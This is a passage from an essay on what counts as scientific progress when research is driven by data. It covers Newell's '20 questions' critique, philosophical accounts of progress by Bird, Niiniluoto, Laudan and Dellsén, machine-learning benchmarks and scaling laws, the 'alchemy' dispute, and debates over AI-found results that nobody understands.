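The computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell had raised a different worry in 1973, in a paper called *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*. His colleagues kept discovering separate effects and using them to settle either-or questions, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. They hoped that enough answers would reveal how the mind works, as in the game. Newell had no complaint about the quality of their experiments, but he thought the answers were not combining into a general explanation. Thirty more years of the same work, he thought, might leave psychologists with a longer list of effects and no better understanding of the mind. He recommended building complete models of how people perform a task, and using a single model for many tasks.

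If Newell was right, better replication will not be enough, because reliable effects could still be disconnected from one another. This also counts against the simplest version of the phenomena-first view. Kepler's laws were useful to Newton partly because they described all the planets in the same terms. Psychology experiments on the same question, by contrast, often differ in their tasks, participants and instructions all at once, so when the results disagree, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible.

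In *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature* (2022), Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues proposed to solve this by designing many experiments together. One of their examples is whether groups perform better than individuals. Researchers would list the ways experiments on that question can differ, such as the type of task, group size and how members communicate. Each combination of settings is a possible experiment, and fifteen features with three settings each give over 14 million combinations. The researchers would therefore run a sample, and could let an algorithm choose the experiments likely to be most informative. They would then judge theories by how well they predict the results of combinations nobody has tried.

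Something similar has worked for decisions about risk. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published an experiment in which people chose between gambles in nearly 10,000 different problems, compared with the few dozen typically used in earlier research. Using machine learning, they rediscovered several older theories from the data and found a more accurate one. But gambles are unusually easy to study, because a few probabilities and amounts of money describe each one completely.

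Critics of the proposal doubted that most of psychology is like that. Nobody has an agreed list of the ways two conversations can differ, and choosing the features takes some theory about what matters. Running thousands of experiments also doesn't help if the questionnaire they all use is a poor measure. And the method favours well-funded laboratories and tasks that people can do quickly online. Almaatouq and colleagues accept that researchers have to draw on theory to choose the features, but they think writing the choices down is an advantage because others can then dispute them.

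Their method could work without some of the guidance that Rubin thinks only an explanation can give. Researchers who measured self-esteem in hundreds of situations might discover that the difference between men and women depends on status, even if nobody had predicted it. But they could discover this only if somebody had thought to record people's status.

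## What counts as progress in data-driven research?

If researchers ran thousands of experiments the way Almaatouq and colleagues propose, they could end up with a long list of reliable results. Newell worried that such a list might not amount to progress. Whether it does depends on what scientists are supposed to accumulate, and philosophers have given four main answers.

Suppose a field spends ten years on large health surveys and finds 1,000 associations like the one between cats and blood pressure. All of them hold up in new samples, but nobody can explain any of them. How much progress has the field made?

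### Four accounts of progress

Dellsén points out in *Scientific Progress* that the obvious definition of progress, discovering truths, leaves out some of the best examples. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. J. J. Thomson then found electrons in them, Rutherford found the nucleus, and Bohr explained why hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths. All their theories of the atom were false, strictly speaking, but each later one improved on the one before.

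In *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*, Niiniluoto defines progress as getting closer to the truth. He measures closeness by how similar the world would be to the real one if the theory were true. But similarity depends on the vocabulary used to describe the world. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster predicted cold, rainy and windy weather and made one mistake, while another predicted cold, dry and still weather and made three. The philosopher David Miller introduces two new words. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. The actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. In these terms, the first forecaster got all three wrong, and the second was wrong only about the heat. Niiniluoto needs a reason to count mistakes in the ordinary words, as most people would, especially since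 scientific revolutions often change the vocabulary.

Larry Laudan defined scientific progress without reference to truth. He scored a theory by the number and importance of the problems it solves, minus its anomalies and its conceptual problems, such as contradictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002), a theory solves a problem in Laudan's sense if a statement of the problem follows from it, and an anomaly is a problem that the theory cannot solve but a rival can. But problems are hard to count. Newton's mechanics gives the position of Mars at every moment, which could be one solved problem or infinitely many. Laudan's standard also rewards solutions to imaginary problems. In the fourteenth century Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds, and a theory explaining why would have counted as progress.

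Bird (2007) argues in *What is Scientific Progress?* that progress is the accumulation of knowledge, which has to be true and supported by evidence. His example is René Blondlot, a French physicist who announced that he had discovered "N-rays" based on faint glows he thought he saw. N-rays don't exist, but Bird says that even if they did, Blondlot's announcement wouldn't have counted as progress because his evidence was too poor.

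In a 2016 paper, Dellsén argues that science progresses when understanding increases, meaning that scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world than before. They don't need good evidence at the time. In 1905 Einstein explained why tiny particles in a liquid jitter, using a theory of heat that was still speculative, and Dellsén counts this as progress from the start.

Here is how the four would judge the 1,000 associations, along with two variations:

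| Account | 1,000 replicated associations | The same 1,000, true but only guessed | A thoroughly false theory that implies 300 of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledge (Bird) | Progress | None | None |
| Closer to the truth (Niiniluoto) | Progress | Progress | Probably none |
| More problems solved (Laudan) | Little or none | Little or none | Progress |
| More understanding (Dellsén) | Progress, if they support predictions | Progress, if they support predictions | None |

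Laudan is the only one who would give the field almost no credit, because no theory implies the associations and so nobody has solved a problem. If somebody invented a theory that implied 300 of them, that theory would gain 300 solved problems, and every rival theory would gain 300 anomalies.

Dellsén's verdict is more surprising, because one of his arguments against Bird is about an unexplained correlation. Births outside Berlin's hospitals once rose along with the number of storks around the city. Dellsén says that people who learn this gain knowledge but no understanding, since it doesn't help them explain or predict births. But the correlation is useless for prediction only because nobody expects it to last. He also says that someone who can forecast the weather from barometer readings partly understands the weather. By that standard, someone who could forecast births from stork numbers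 year after year would partly understand births. So his account supports Claim 3 less than one might expect from an account based on understanding.

It is harder to say how much progress the associations represent. Bird imagines researchers who count, measure and classify billions of grains of sand on a beach. He admits that this would add little to progress, but says his account isn't about the rate of progress. Dellsén answers that if every bit of knowledge counts as progress, a field set up to collect trivia could be well organised. The many papers based on NHANES illustrate his point. But Bird has a good counterexample, which Shan (2022) reports in *Philosophical Analyses of Scientific Progress*. Bird says that learning that X-rays exist was progress, even without any new understanding.

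Dellsén can also say that unexplained findings *promote* progress without constituting it. *Promoting Scientific Progress* defines promoting progress roughly as raising the amount of progress one can expect. If one association in a hundred eventually leads to an explanation, publishing 1,000 of them leads to ten explanations on average.

### What researchers claim for their own work

Gal, Calder and Sternthal (2026), in *Three strategies for claiming research progress*, identified three grounds on which consumer researchers claim to have contributed something. These also apply to the cat survey. If cat owners reliably have lower blood pressure, researchers can claim to have established an effect. They can claim a theory of the effect, such as that cats calm people. Or they can claim a wider framework, such as a theory of how company affects the body, which would also cover dogs, spouses and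 flatmates.

Gal and colleagues classified recent articles in the leading journals and found that the field relied overwhelmingly on theories of single effects and rarely offered a framework. An earlier version of their paper, *Alternative Strategies for Claiming Confidence in Research*, says that a theory of an effect should identify the main conditions under which the effect will or won't occur. Knowing those conditions is useful, but a thousand such theories could be as disconnected as a thousand effects, and that disconnection bothered Newell. Such theories are also worthless if the effects aren't real. Gal and colleagues recommend combining the three strategies.

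### Finding the few variables that matter

In *Science in a High-Dimensional World*, John Wentworth proposes another goal, which is to find the variables that must be held fixed for a result to repeat. He imagines early scientists who want to know what determines a sled's speed down a slope. For all they know, it could be the angle of the slope, the phase of the moon or a curse. They standardise one thing after another, and once about a dozen are fixed, the sled reaches the same speed every time.

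This may sound useless, since real hills are not standardised. But the moon and billions of other things changed between runs while the speed stayed the same, so the scientists have learned that none of those things matters once the dozen are fixed. In symbols,

I(speed; Z | the dozen) ≈ 0 for any other variable Z,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells you about another. If the dozen variables predict the speed to within 1%, everything else in the universe can only affect the remaining 1%.

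By this standard, the field with 1,000 associations has barely started. Almost everything in a health survey is correlated, and a longer list of correlations doesn't show which variables matter. But suppose researchers compared people of the same age, income and smoking habits, and 950 of the associations disappeared. They would have replaced most of the list with three variables. Wentworth could count that as a large step forward even if nobody knew how income affects health.

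He acknowledges that air pressure might affect sleds, and that experiments run only at normal pressure would miss the effect. He answers that if no laboratory has ever varied the pressure by accident, it probably doesn't vary much where people use sleds either, so the results will hold until someone uses a sled at a very different pressure, such as in space.

A reviewer of the post objected that most medical research tries to find out whether one treatment helps with one condition. A doctor can learn that from a randomized trial without knowing what else affects the disease. Using prediction to decide which variables matter can also lead researchers to mistake a result for a cause. The sled's average speed follows exactly from the length of the slope and the time the sled takes, so no other variable can improve the prediction once those two are known. But the time is a result of whatever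 makes the sled fast or slow. Wentworth's scientists avoid this mistake because they fix their variables before letting the sled go. Someone with only survey data would need causal assumptions to avoid it.

### Progress by competition

Machine learning has advanced quickly with little theory, much of it through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. In the ImageNet competition, teams trained programs on 1.2 million labelled photographs and tested them on new photographs from the same 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network failed to include the right category among its top five guesses 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the next best team's program. By 2017 the best error rate was below 3%.

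The statistician David Donoho attributes the field's rapid progress to this way of working. Researchers share their data and code and compete for the best score, so others can quickly check an improvement and build on it, even if no one can explain it. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht has defended a similar view, and he has also tested how far the scores can be trusted. In 2019 he and his colleagues collected a new set of test photographs, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. The programs' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking stayed largely the same, so the original scores were a better guide to which programs were best than to how accurate they would be on new photographs.

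Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, says that this kind of testing substitutes for understanding in AI, and lists some ways it can go wrong. The test questions may have been in the model's training data. The model may also have learned a shortcut, like the image classifiers that recognised cows much better on grass than on a beach. Small changes in the choice of benchmarks can also change which method ranks first.

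### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Recht and Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, received an award at the field's main conference for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which he and Recht published a few days later, explained that by alchemy they meant a method that produces practical results, and that they didn't intend the word as an insult. They were worried about the growing gap between those results and anyone's understanding of them. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) noted that alchemists had apparently made many practical discoveries too, and compared them with people who made secret codes before cryptography had a mathematical theory.

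One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. Its inventors thought it worked by reducing shifts in the signals each layer receives from the previous one. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added noise that made these shifts worse, and the networks still trained well, so batch normalization probably works for a different reason.

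In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but said that inventing new methods is also an important goal, and that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them. He also thought that researchers had neglected neural networks for more than a decade because the theory was lacking. Rahimi replied in *Response to Yann LeCun* that he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, not more mathematics, so that newcomers could learn what the experts had worked out by trial and error.

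The history of flight gives some support to both men. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that the Wright brothers flew before anyone had a full theory of aerodynamics, as LeCun would expect. But the brothers had also tested wings in a wind tunnel and compiled detailed tables of lift and drag. The tables didn't explain these forces, but they were a great improvement on building another aeroplane to see whether it would fly.

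### Predicting a model before training it

The nearest thing machine learning has to the Wrights' tables is its scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls steadily as researchers use more computation, C, provided they divide it well between a bigger model and more training:

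loss ∝ C^(−0.05).

Using ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67 with ten times the computation and to 2.38 with a hundred times. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Like Balmer's formula for hydrogen, the scaling laws gave good predictions before anyone had a settled explanation for them.

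Scaling laws can also mislead. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any extra computation on making models bigger. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that this left models too large and trained on too little text. They built a model a quarter of the size of DeepMind's previous one, trained it on more than four times as much text for about the same computation, and got better results. They found the mistake by training more than 400 models, without needing to explain why the laws hold.

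Biderman and colleagues say that researchers rarely predict what a model will do before training it, and they call scaling laws a notable exception. But scaling laws predict loss, which is not what most people care about. For properties such as bias, researchers usually describe in great detail what a model does after training. Biderman and colleagues contrast this with Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid from Madagascar with nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that a moth with a long enough tongue must exist. Naturalists found it about four decades later. Nguyen similarly complains that successes in AI usually come from exploration and seldom from confirming a prediction.

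Biderman and colleagues suggest three signs of progress: researchers can predict a property of a model before its training is finished, intervene when training is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want. They add that these abilities are necessary for a science of AI but not sufficient, because someone could have all three by fitting curves and trying out recipes. That claim goes further than their evidence requires. Part of their complaint is that researchers often study a single model, though a finding may not hold for another model trained in the same way from a different random starting point. This is a reason to establish stable phenomena first, as Nak and colleagues recommend for psychology, which researchers can do before they have an explanation.

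### Correct answers that nobody understands

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine a more helpful version of Deutsch's oracle. This version could supply a working vaccine or a correct proof but would still give no reasons. They think people should use its answers, but they argue that lasting human understanding, shared among many people, is an indispensable aim of science and that the oracle's answers don't achieve it.

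Heidari and Mohseni distinguish "verified" findings, which researchers have checked by accepted methods, from "understood" ones, which members of the scientific community can also explain, defend and challenge. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results found by an AI model, many with proofs that a computer could check. The proofs establish that the theorems are true, but a mathematician can check a proof line by line without seeing why the theorem holds. Heidari and Mohseni call such results "potential progress" until people understand them.

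Heidari and Mohseni say that a world relying on the oracle would have knowledge but would still have lost something, so their view is not Claim 3. They argue that understanding is valuable in itself, that people need it to notice and correct mistakes, and that a society can't really govern what it is unable to question. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, compares the situation to chess, where grandmasters trust a computer's move because the computer wins, even when they can't explain the move. He fears that scientists with accurate but incomprehensible theories couldn't extend them or know when they fail.

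The worry about mistakes is serious, although people can catch some mistakes without understanding a system. Meteorologists, for example, can compare an AI model's hurricane forecasts with where the storms went. This works well because forecasters soon find out if they were wrong. Checking predictions against outcomes would work badly for a drug whose side effects took thirty years to appear.

The main reply is that science also aims to predict and control. The philosopher Heather Douglas defines progress as a growing capacity to predict, control, manipulate and intervene, and by that standard the oracle would bring enormous progress. Niiniluoto, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, objects that this reduces scientific progress to technological progress. But Dellsén, whose account Heidari and Mohseni adopt, counts reliable prediction as partial understanding. If a barometer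 can give someone a partial understanding of the weather, an oracle presumably could too.

The two sides differ less in practice than they seem to. Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use a treatment as soon as trials had shown that it works, and they concede that in an emergency researchers might skip trying to understand it. They want papers to state whether anybody can explain an AI's finding, and funders to pay first for explaining the findings whose failure would do the most damage. They admit that the same money could have gone towards finding more treatments.

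### Four tests for a data-driven result

Readers can judge a result without choosing among these accounts. They can ask whether it replicates, holds under new conditions, narrows the possible explanations, and can guide an intervention. Research on breastfeeding shows how much the answers can differ between two associations from the same survey.

In Britain, children who were breastfed have slightly lower blood pressure on average than other children, and they score higher on IQ tests. Several studies have found each association, so both pass the first test. But better-off British mothers are more likely to breastfeed, and their children may be healthier and score higher for reasons other than breastfeeding.

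In 2011 Marie-Jo Brion and colleagues compared British children with children from the Brazilian city of Pelotas, where rich and poor mothers had breastfed at similar rates. In Britain, breastfed children had higher IQ scores and lower blood pressure. In Pelotas they also had higher IQ scores, but their blood pressure was about the same as other children's, so only the association with IQ had transferred. The comparison also narrowed the explanations for the association with blood pressure. If breast milk itself lowered blood pressure, it should have done so in Brazil too. A confounder such as family income would explain why the association appeared only in Britain.

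The last test needs an experiment. Researchers in Belarus randomly assigned maternity hospitals to run a programme that encouraged breastfeeding or to carry on as usual. At six, children from the hospitals with the programme had higher IQ scores, but their blood pressure was no lower. A British doctor could still use breastfeeding as a weak clue to which children will have high blood pressure, but she would have no good reason to recommend it for prevention.
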